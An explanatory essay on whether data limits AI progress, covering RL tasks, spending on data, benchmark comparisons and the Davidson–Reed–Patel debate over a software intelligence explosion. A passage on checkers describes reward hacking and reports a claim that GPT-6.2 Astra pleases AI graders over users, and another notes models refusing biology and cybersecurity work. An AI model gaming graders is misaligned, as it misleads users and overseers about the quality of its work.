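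Models can also attempt these tasks quickly and without causing harm. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to master chess in four hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars have taken decades. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cited in Transformer, explain that safety and practical limits slow each round of learning on the road. Laboratory science has a similar problem because checking a claim may require a real experiment.

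The supply of suitable tasks is limited even in code and mathematics. willdepue says RL temporarily eased the shortage of web text by drawing on another untapped resource, the gradable problems already online. He thinks developers are quickly running out of hard ones. New expert tasks take a lot of effort to produce. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialised suppliers to make the 206 tasks in their benchmark, and a training programme may need far more.

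A poor checker can do more damage than a shortage of tasks. Suppose the checker for the lentil question accepts any reply that contains the number 1,050. A reply listing every whole number from 1 to 2,000 would always pass, so training would reinforce it over honest arithmetic that succeeds a quarter of the time. This is called reward hacking. thezvi complains that GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which may not be what the user wanted. Kan and colleagues find OpenAI's newest models unpleasant to work with, and guess that the company pushed RL very far with poor examples of good replies. Neither source has inside knowledge of how OpenAI trained the model, but if they are right, a developer can have plenty of compute and tasks and still be short of good data.

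### How well it scales

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in 2025 that RL scales poorly. From charts that OpenAI had published for its early reasoning models, he estimated that matching the improvement from using 100 times more compute to answer each question would take about 10,000 times more compute for RL. In his view, developers could increase RL compute enough to achieve the early gains because they had started with very little, and they can't repeat such an increase once RL takes up a large part of the training budget.

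His critics reply that what developers scale matters as much as the amount. Better tasks and better synthetic data can produce larger gains from each unit of compute, and weak returns from more average web text don't imply weak returns from all training. They also point to large gains on practical programming tests.

The ECI's steady growth of 14 points a year cannot settle this. Ord's critics would expect it, but it is also consistent with his view if developers have kept that pace only by increasing compute many times over. The table of success rates suggests a partial reconciliation, because extra compute helps little on tasks that are too easy or far too hard for the model and much more on tasks it can sometimes do. Returns to RL compute therefore depend on a continuing supply of tasks of the right difficulty.

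### What developers pay for

As free text becomes harder to find, developers buy or commission data. willdepue's examples include licences for private collections, projects such as Anthropic's scanning of books, and new material from human experts, who already supply a large share of the hard tasks for reinforcement learning. He says demand has moved from unskilled labelling toward records of specialised work, live practice environments and difficult tests.

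He estimates spending at roughly $7 billion a year across all outside suppliers, not counting developers' own efforts, but doesn't explain how he got the figure. He also repeats a rumour that one supplier, Mercor, has about $2 billion in revenue, which would be more than a quarter of the total. Transformer reports only that spending on external data has risen to billions of dollars a year over the past two years. That supports the order of magnitude, but is as consistent with $3 billion as with $7 billion.

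His forecast of more than $100 billion a year by 2030 is much less secure. Spending would have to grow by about 94% a year to reach that from $7 billion in four years. He also calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but a tenfold rise would reach only $70 billion. The forecast depends on his view that data and compute are equally important and should therefore attract comparable investment. Scaling laws show that larger models need more data, but they don't predict its price, and developers took most of their earlier data from the web for very little.

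Developers still spend far more on compute than on external data: tens of billions of dollars compared with billions, according to Transformer. But it adds that purchases are only part of the cost of data. Developers also use their own staff and chips to generate it, and some guesses put this at around 20% of compute. If the industry spent $50 billion on compute, for example, that share would be worth $10 billion, more than the $7 billion of outside purchases in DePue's estimate. Data would then account for $17 billion of a combined $57 billion, or 30%, though only the $7 billion would appear as payments for data.

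More spending may not quickly increase the supply of RL environments. Peter McIntyre, chief executive of Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that a shortage of human expertise severely limits how many can be made. His company builds environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. This work requires people who are skilled at attacking AI systems, and there are "only so many" top experts to hire. McIntyre warned that developers who rush will "just produce slop".

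Both men have reasons to stress scarcity. McIntyre sells the environments that he says are hard to make. In his essay, DePue discloses no stake in the data industry, but he recommends it as a source of great businesses. He also says he has seen firsthand how much data quality varies. Their accounts are still plausible, since Kan and colleagues also had to find specialists to write their tasks.

Owners of private data may be unwilling to sell it. A reader replying to willdepue argues that large companies will insist that developers keep none of their data, because selling it would give away their advantage. The reader adds that many publishers who made deals with OpenAI in 2023 and 2024 have come to regret them.

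### What the spending implies

Developers would be unlikely to pay billions of dollars for data that did not improve their models, so the spending is evidence against the strongest form of the claim, that more data is no longer useful. It is weaker evidence that data is the main bottleneck, because developers spend more on compute and may buy data for several reasons.

Competition can drive spending on new data. Suppose two developers can each buy a dataset for $100 million, and a developer that has it while its rival doesn't will take $150 million of profit from the rival. Buying is the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival hasn't bought the dataset, the buyer gains $50 million after paying for it. If the rival has, buying costs $100 million but prevents a loss of $150 million. Both therefore buy, and each ends up $100 million worse off than if neither had. The $200 million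 they spent is a poor measure of how much the data advanced AI. Still, the dataset must improve the models in some way that customers notice, or having it would not shift profit from one developer to the other.

Cheap capital may also explain spending on new data. When investors are generous, developers can buy more of everything, including data with a small expected benefit. Comparing growth in spending on data and compute would be more informative, because faster growth in data spending would suggest that data is becoming relatively more valuable, or at least more expensive. Public figures are too rough for this comparison. A shortage could also keep spending low. If there are few suitable experts, a developer may want ten times as many tasks but be unable to buy them at a reasonable price.

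The kind of data developers buy is better evidence of what they lack than the amount they spend. According to DePue, the market is growing for difficult tasks and records of specialised work, which address quality and coverage. If developers mainly lacked quantity, they would probably buy general prose in bulk. This pattern is consistent with leading models having already learned most of what ordinary web text can teach them but still lacking data for particular skills.

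### Whether uneven data explains uneven ability

lvwerra supports his claim that uneven data causes uneven ability with some history. Early models were good at things that are plentiful on the web, such as recipes and gift ideas, and bad at code and mathematics, where good examples were sparse. They improved after developers collected better data for those subjects. Science remains difficult, he says, because papers report the end of the process and rarely record the failed experiments and discussions that led to it.

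If he is right, models should do better in fields with more data. The table shows scores that OpenAI published in November 2026, as listed by the Polish technology site Tabletowo in *OpenAI odzyskuje prowadzenie. GPT-6.2 imponuje wynikami*.

| Benchmark | Type of work | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenchCAD Core | 3D parts from drawings | 83.5% | 82.5% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Scientific work at a computer terminal | 73.3% | 77.1% |
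| Agents' Last Exam | Professional tasks in many fields | 72.8% | 78.3% |
| AutomationBench | Business processes | 51.4% | 52.4% |
| FrontierCode | Changes to code | 45.6% | 44.2% |
| Harvey LAB-AA | Legal analysis | 7.2% | 15.0% |

The models score lower on code, the field with the richest data, than on science. This does not necessarily contradict him, because the tests differ in difficulty and a low score need not mean a weak ability. The law test is especially strict: one material error, such as an invented citation, reduces the score for a whole assignment to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The science test covers work at a computer, which a program can often check, and leaves out most of the laboratory work that lvwerra had in mind.

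Changes within a single field are a better guide. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on FrontierMath's hardest problems in early 2026, and that Claude Fable 5 later scored 88%. Developers can make and check mathematics data cheaply, so this gain fits the theory. But the best score on the IKEA furniture test also rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and few people would consider flat-pack furniture a data-rich subject. Developers don't disclose what data they add for each subject, so outsiders can't tell whether new data, more compute or better methods produced either gain.

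lvwerra's claim that models tend to fail on novel tasks seems too strong for the newest ones. The author of One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, who had early access to Fable 5.2, asked it to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. He knew of no public instructions for doing this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard, worked out how to operate it and wrote six games. It was using skills from programming, where training data is plentiful, so the example shows that a model can apply what it knows to an unfamiliar device, but not that it can do without data on the underlying skill. The author still found many areas in which the model falls well behind people.

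### Whether private data is pulling models apart

DePue and lvwerra both regard data as the bottleneck, but they expect different outcomes. DePue attributes the similarity between models to the internet data they share, and expects private data to make them differ. DePue says this has already begun, with OpenAI ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity because each collected data for those subjects. lvwerra expects the best models to end up at roughly the same level because competitors can train on the answers of any model available to customers.

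OpenAI's original lead in mathematics did not last. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scored 88% on FrontierMath's hardest problems, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about 75%. By September OpenAI was ahead again, when Lee gave GPT-6 Astra a record 170 points on a mathematics-only version of the ECI. If private data produced OpenAI's original lead, Anthropic matched its effect within months, whether by collecting similar data or in some other way.

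Results in software engineering support DePue more. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 points on the whole index but trailed it by 3 points, 164 to 167, on the software version. Two months later, Kan and colleagues still called GPT-6.2 Astra bad at software engineering, even though it came first overall on their benchmark. It was only 1.4 percentage points behind Fable 5.2 on FrontierCode, however, so its weakness depends on the test. OpenAI's own comparison favours Astra most in law, where it scores about twice as high as Fable.

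These comparisons also have flaws. OpenAI ran the two models at different effort settings, and on Agents' Last Exam its model's score covers 122 tasks, while Fable's covers only 113. Cybersecurity is even harder to compare because safety filters make some models refuse the work, and PYMNTS reports that OpenAI offers its specialist model, GPT-6 Cyber, only to approved customers. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has the best GDPx score in biology, but Kan and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse more often.

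The results so far show models with somewhat different strengths and leads that change hands quickly. They don't show that private data caused the differences, because developers tend to put extra staff and compute into the same subjects as the data. They also don't fully support lvwerra, because open-weight models have stayed about four months behind. Both men could be right if developers repeatedly gain an advantage from new data and lose it as rivals catch up. lvwerra makes an exception for models that a developer never releases, because nobody outside the company can train on their answers. If private data makes the most difference in those models, public benchmarks won't show it.

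## Arguments about data limits on the way to superintelligence

The record of scores and spending covers only the past, while the claim about superintelligence is a forecast. In the September 2026 Forethought essay that separates quantity, quality and coverage, Tom Davidson details how data shortages could affect progress toward superintelligence. He expects shortages to slow a software intelligence explosion but not to prevent one. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses this term for a period in which AI systems become dramatically more capable through better software alone, running on existing chips. Better training methods and better data both count as software.

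### Davidson's three phases

| Phase | Shortages that matter, in Davidson's view | Effect he expects |
|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Quantity and quality, which already reduce the gains from pretraining, and perhaps coverage of research skills | Possibly a significant delay |
| Software intelligence explosion | Quality and coverage, but not quantity | A minor slowdown; he would be surprised if it more than doubled the time taken |
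| Spread through the economy | Coverage of particular jobs | A short delay, with AI learning most work in competitive industries within a year |

In the first phase, developers keep scaling until AI matches people at AI research. Code is plentiful, but few records show research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth running. If skills learned through RL continue to transfer poorly to new tasks, developers may have to record researchers' screens or build practice tasks for most parts of AI research. Davidson, one of the more optimistic writers on the subject, says he has not focused on this phase, but his view of it contradicts the claim that data no longer limits progress.

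The second phase begins roughly when an AI company would make as much research progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The two together would achieve much more than either alone. In a rough calculation, Davidson supposes that humans and AI together supply ten times as much research labour as before, and that labour and compute matter about equally to progress. Software would then improve about three times as fast (√10 ≈ 3.2), and AI as a whole about twice as fast.

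He doesn't expect the quantity of data to matter in this phase. Software progress means getting the same abilities from less compute and less data, and researchers can reuse the same dataset in every experiment. He acknowledges that much of the measured software progress may have come from better data, which would weaken this argument. If so, and if data becomes harder to improve, progress will be slower than forecasts based on the past trend suggest.

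### Two sources of delay

The first delay arises because people will have written nothing about the techniques that AI invents. Today's models understand the Transformer because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. The original paper alone would not have been enough. If AI invents a replacement, the next model will have only a few AI-written papers to learn from. AI may therefore do worse than people at using the techniques it invents, even if it matches them at using existing ones.

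Davidson calls this burden a "paradigm tax". Developers could deal with it by having AI write a large and varied set of examples, or by finding training methods that need fewer examples. Either approach would take time and compute.

The other delay comes at what he calls the human-quality ceiling, the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Developers are already buying data close to it. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models for training. Developers can find, filter or buy better data until they reach the ceiling, but after that AI has to make better data from scratch, by thinking for a long time about each demonstration or by designing tasks harder than any existing software project.

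Davidson thinks this is possible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is often easier than solving it. Human experts already write tasks they could not complete themselves. He also notes that data in many fields has been approaching the ceiling for some time, so if progress in those fields has not slowed, the effect he is concerned about is probably small.

### A constant handicap and a growing one

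Davidson's main reply is that these delays lengthen every step of progress but don't change whether each step is shorter than the last. In a footnote to the Forethought essay, he supposes that AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, then one month to reach superintelligence. With a data shortage, the first step might take six months and the second one and a half months, so progress would still accelerate.

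To see what this reply depends on, suppose that four equal steps in capability would take 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months with plentiful data.

| Effect of the data shortage | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 22.5 months |
| Every step takes 50% longer | 18 | 9 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 33.75 months |
| Every step takes six months longer | 18 | 12 | 9 | 7.5 | 46.5 months |
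| Steps take 1.5, 3, 6 and 12 times as long | 18 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 72 months |

The second row is Davidson's case, and his arithmetic is right. In the last row, the handicap doubles at each step and exactly cancels the acceleration. If it grew any faster, each step would take longer than the one before. The steps keep shortening only if s × h is less than 1, where s is the fraction of the previous step's length that each step would take with plentiful data, and h is the factor by which the handicap grows at each step. Here s is 0.5, so h must stay below 2. If each step would be only 20% shorter than the last with plentiful data, s is 0.8 and h must stay below 1.25.

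The third row describes a delay that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as waiting for people to record their work. With this delay, the steps still get shorter, but none can take less than six months, so the later steps cannot take only weeks.

The handicap could grow. Each new generation of techniques could be further from anything people have written about, so AI might have to produce more of its own teaching material each time. Mistakes in that material could also accumulate, as in the experiments on model collapse. But the handicap could also shrink. Once developers have a method that learns new concepts from a few examples, the paradigm tax no longer applies. AI could also practise a new technique in thousands of copies at once, which no human researcher can do. Davidson describes a version in which passing the ceiling helps. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches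 human quality, past trends already include that drag, and that drag would stop growing once AI was past the ceiling. He thinks a single slowdown at the ceiling is more likely.

All four rows assume that the steps would shorten if data were plentiful, which is disputed. Some software improvements work well only in large training runs, and the number of chips would grow slowly during a software intelligence explosion. Davidson says this could "very plausibly" block the explosion. He counts it as a shortage of compute, so his confidence about data does not imply that he is confident an explosion will happen.

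### Evidence that would separate the two cases

A growing handicap should be visible in developers' records. The relevant figures are the hours of expert work and the amount of compute used to produce data for each equal gain in ability, across several generations of models. Increases in these figures would not be enough to refute Davidson, because AI might also produce data faster. His argument fails only if the difficulty of getting suitable data grows faster than the speed of producing it.

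*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes experiments to measure how much of the apparent progress in software came from data. One way would be to train models with an old and a new method, each on an old and a new dataset. If the new method helps little without the new data, forecasts based on past software progress have treated gains from data as gains from algorithms. Repeating the experiment for several generations of models would show whether the dependence on data was growing.

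Outsiders can do little of this because the data that would settle these questions is inside AI companies, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes. The podcast episode, in which Davidson argues that data limits would not stop the explosion, also discusses the case for making the companies' data public.

The public evidence is mixed. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* reports that each further task is becoming more expensive to solve and that generalisation is patchy, as would be expected in the early stages of a growing handicap. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* describes a similar economic argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. It also reports that METR, after an investigation inside Anthropic, guesses that AI is responsible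 for about 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. That estimate relies on private data and on Anthropic's own measure of capability. Even if the estimate is right, it covers a period when developers could still draw on human experts and human-written records, so it doesn't show what happens when those sources run out.

### Learning methods and trained models

Davidson answers most objections about missing data by arguing that AI will learn to need less of it. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens by adulthood. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens are about 165,000 times as many, which illustrates the room for improvement.

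Patel also shows that larger models cannot close this gap. Under the 2022 scaling-law constants, the parameter term of the loss is 0.28/0.34, or 82%, of the data term in a model that uses its compute as efficiently as possible. An infinitely large model would have no parameter term, so its data term could be 1.82 times as large for the same loss. It would then need less text by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5 (Patel rounds this to 10). Approaching human sample efficiency would therefore require a different way of learning.

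Davidson sees several possible ways around data limits during a software intelligence explosion. AI researchers could improve the training algorithms, though he is unsure that this alone would match people. They could improve in-context learning, in which a model picks up a skill from material in its current session, without changing its parameters. They could also have AI turn a little real experience into a lot of practice material, or search for an entirely new approach.

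All of this work could take place on computers, and sceptics doubt that the results would carry over to hospitals and factories. Davidson replies that people confuse trained models with learning methods. A network that DeepMind's AlphaZero program has trained on chess cannot play Go, but the program can learn Go from scratch. Engineers developed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters on the savanna, yet people use it to master physics. Developers could also test for transfer directly by developing a method on code and mathematics, then measuring how quickly it learns a video game, specialist accounting software, a government computer system and a few physical tasks.

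His three examples are better evidence that a learning method can transfer to new fields than that it can learn from little data. AlphaZero trained on 40 million games of self-play, as the AI researcher Steven Byrnes notes in a discussion of the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*. Transformers also usually need large datasets in each new field. Only human learning both transfers widely and needs little data. It shows that such a method can exist, but not that AI can find one within months.

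### Skills that nobody has recorded

The most direct challenge comes from Tom Reed, a former researcher at GovAI, an AI governance research centre. He accepts that AI may automate much of AI research but denies that superintelligence in other fields would quickly follow. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that for most tasks, the necessary data doesn't exist in any form that developers can use, so even a system a thousand times better at learning from data would not overcome the problem.

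The web contains plenty of writing about most jobs, but few records of people doing them. Training on it is like teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Code is an exception because the text is itself the work. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, making up for the missing programming data would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. He thinks AI lacks comparable data for most other work, such as negotiating with an armed group or choosing the drone design that would most help Ukraine.

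AI research has the same problem on a smaller scale. Reed told Transformer that the research consists of many skills people learn through experience, such as running a vast computing cluster, coordinating dozens of projects and manufacturing the chips. Experts use much of this knowledge without ever having written it down. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, developers would need months of recordings, the first attempt to use them would fail, and such setbacks would add several years.

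Reed does not think simulations can fill the gap either, because AI cannot measure whether it has improved at a task without a reliable way to score it. Even in programming, he writes, software maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known benchmark. In business, the missing information may not exist until customers see a product and decide whether to buy it, so an AI could not look it up beforehand, however intelligent it was.

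Davidson's distinction between methods and models partly addresses this. AI that learns as efficiently as a person does could start a job with little relevant data and learn from experience, as new employees do. His third phase also includes gathering data from real workplaces, so he doesn't claim that AI can learn every job in isolation. An AI company can observe and correct mistakes in AI research in its own workplace, so tacit knowledge is a smaller obstacle to automating that research than to automating chip manufacturing, which happens elsewhere.

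Reed anticipates this reply and doubts that AI researchers could judge which learning method was best without a varied set of real problems to test the methods on. Davidson's plan to test on very different digital tasks seems a reasonable partial answer, but those tasks all give quick feedback and can be reset after a failure, whereas negotiating with an armed group gives slow feedback and can't be reset. The better Reed's argument applies to a job, the more likely AI is to need experience of that job, and the pace of the job then limits how fast AI can learn.

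### Demonstrations and repairs, one skill at a time

Patel's June essay makes a related argument about how developers add skills today. RL works only if a model sometimes succeeds, so developers need human demonstrations to get it started. Patel thinks they need enormous numbers of these in every field. He cites data suppliers' job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write realistic legal filings. He says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write examples, marking guides and explanations of their reasoning.

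RL environments may have the same limitation. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds them, which describes an engineer spending a week on an environment to correct a single failure in a leading model. If an occupation involved 5,000 such failures, correcting them all would take one engineer about 100 years. A team of 100 engineers could finish in a year, but covering 1,000 occupations in that time would take 100,000 engineers. The total would be much smaller if each correction also fixed related failures, but Reed argues that if RL generalised that well, AI companies would have demonstrated it by now.

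A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expects developers to have spent tens of billions of dollars on custom environments by the time AI can automate AI research. The commenter concludes that if progress until then has needed so much outside effort, software alone may not sustain it afterwards.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argues that if models will soon learn on the job, teaching them each skill beforehand is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI is not close. Davidson answers that developers need to teach only the skills used in AI research this way. The resulting AI would then look for a way to learn the rest from far fewer examples, and could also build training environments itself. This answer works only if AI that learns inefficiently can still discover an efficient way to learn. Reed doubts that it can, because he thinks an automated researcher would be bad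 at inventing new paradigms.

Patel has since moved closer to Davidson's view. In June he left open whether such AI could solve the remaining research problems. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published in November, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030 and considers it plausible as early as 2027. He points to AI's rapid success in mathematics and argues that AI research suits AI even better, because developers mainly care whether a new technique works and can test this by experiment. Models that need as much data as he said in June could still find a method that needs less. But many AI research experiments require large training runs, which take longer and cost more than checking a proof.

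### The case of self-driving cars

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's case study of self-driving cars suggests that the third phase could be slow, because the cars needed slow rounds of practice on real roads. Transformer reports that sceptics expect AI to learn other physical work just as slowly, however good it becomes at research.

Davidson would reply that those cars used inefficient learning methods. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, and a method that good would need far fewer rounds on the road. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* calls this comparison unfair because a teenager has already spent well over a decade learning how objects and people move. The post cites an experiment in which researchers disguised familiar objects in a simple video game, such as ladders and keys. Players of the original game finished in under two minutes, while players of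 the disguised version took more than 20. Much of people's apparent learning efficiency may therefore come from earlier experience.

Byrnes agrees that the comparison is unfair but points out that no known method lets an AI learn to drive in 30 hours, even after the equivalent of 18 years of exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading. The post's author concedes that some ideas are missing, but gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing method could match human drivers after about two years of varied driving experience.

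The dispute has practical consequences for the third phase. If broad experience makes later learning fast, AI could acquire that experience once and use it in many jobs. But the experience may have to include handling objects and dealing with people, which are scarce in today's training data. Fast learning would not remove every delay either. Even if a car learned to drive in a day, regulators may still want evidence from millions of miles of driving before they accept that it is safe, and that evidence takes time to collect.

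### Three hundred years of experience in four months

For most jobs, Davidson expects developers to collect the remaining data quickly. He calculates that if 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have 300 years' worth of experience. His arithmetic is correct, since this is 4,000 months of work, or 333 years. At 150 working hours a month, it comes to 600,000 hours.

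The recordings would be a small dataset for today's methods. At Patel's estimate of 2,000 words an hour, they would contain about 1.2 billion words, or roughly 1.6 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens are about 20,000 times as many. Video would add much more material, but the plan still depends on developers first finding a way for models to learn from less data.

Three hundred years of work by 1,000 people also differs from one very long career. It covers rare events well, since a crisis that an accountant faces once in 30 years would appear about 11 times. But no recording would cover more than four months of a project, and recordings made from May to August would miss accounts that firms close in December. They would also contain few decisions whose results took years to appear, such as a chief executive's choice of factory site, and 1,000 recordings of such choices would not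 show which were wise.

Cameras record what people do better than why they do it. Workers could explain their reasoning as they go, but according to Transformer, recordings of experts at work are too unstructured for current training methods. Davidson expects future methods to learn from messy data as people do, but he accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because AI would have to shadow the only person who has them.

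Covering 1,000 occupations would require a million volunteers. Paying each of them for 600 hours at $150 an hour, the rate OpenAI reportedly paid the bankers, would cost $90,000 a person and $90 billion in total, about 13 times DePue's estimate of current yearly spending on outside data. Most workers would presumably accept much less for recording a job they were already doing. Money is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle if the data is as valuable as Davidson expects, but employers would have to agree to the recording.

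### Whether firms would share their records

Many firms refuse to share their records for fear of giving away their advantage. Davidson notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on those customers' data.

He gives two reasons to expect this to change. The combined records of many firms could be worth far more to an AI company than to the firms themselves, so the company could offer each firm more than the firm's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. A firm could also keep its advantage by agreeing with the AI company to train a model that works only for that firm. Learning would then be slower, because nobody would combine the records of different firms.

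The first kind of deal can fail even when everyone could gain from it. In Davidson's example, three companies supply the sandwich industry with bread, butter and cheese, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry's profits rise to $9. If only two sell, profits are $5, but the company that held out collects $4 because the others still need it. The two that sold share the remaining $1, which is less than they made before, so no two companies want to sell without the third. A deal among all three is also unstable because each could get $4 by holding out. Keeping all three in the deal would take more than $12, and only $9 is available. One solution is a contract that gives each company $3 and takes effect only if all three sign.

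Exclusive agreements avoid this problem but require trusting the AI company to keep its promise. Employees may also resist recording work that will help replace them. Davidson doubts the law would be a lasting barrier, since firms already give sensitive records to cloud-computing providers, but he expects real delays in heavily regulated industries. He thinks holdouts in competitive industries would have to give in once a rival had adopted AI.

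Reed instead concludes from the same facts that the owners of workplace data have more bargaining power than they realise and should use it. He also suggests that AI companies might enter industries themselves, hiring workers to wear cameras in factories the companies own. This would let them collect data even if existing owners refused to share theirs, but building factories takes years. Davidson's estimate of one year for most work in competitive industries therefore seems plausible for office jobs with many similar employers, but optimistic for specialised manufacturing.

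### What similarity among models adds

Patel takes the narrow gap between rival models as evidence that data drives progress. Followers can copy data by training on a leader's answers, but they cannot copy hidden improvements to its training methods that way. If those improvements mattered most, he argues, followers would find it harder to stay within months of the leaders. If he is right, this would count against forecasts that extrapolate from past progress in algorithms, including Davidson's. However, methods also spread through publications and staff who change employers, so a narrow gap doesn't show whether data or methods mattered more.

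Rival models are close in ability, which also suggests that no developer has yet released a model that learns in a far better way, since such a model should pull ahead in many fields at once. This fits Patel's doubts about past gains in sample efficiency. But it is weak evidence against a future breakthrough, because Davidson expects one to come after AI has automated research.

Similarity between models could matter more if AI does the research. Narayanan wrote in September 2026 that researchers who all use the same or similar models will have increasingly similar ideas, which may slow science even as each researcher gets more done. A company running thousands of copies of one model could have the same problem. Suppose it averages the judgements of 1,000 copies about which experiment to run, and any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.1. The average is then only about as reliable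 as that of ten independent judges, since 1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.1) is about 9.9. Testing more ideas would reveal many of the errors, but experiments use scarce compute and cannot test an idea that none of the copies has.
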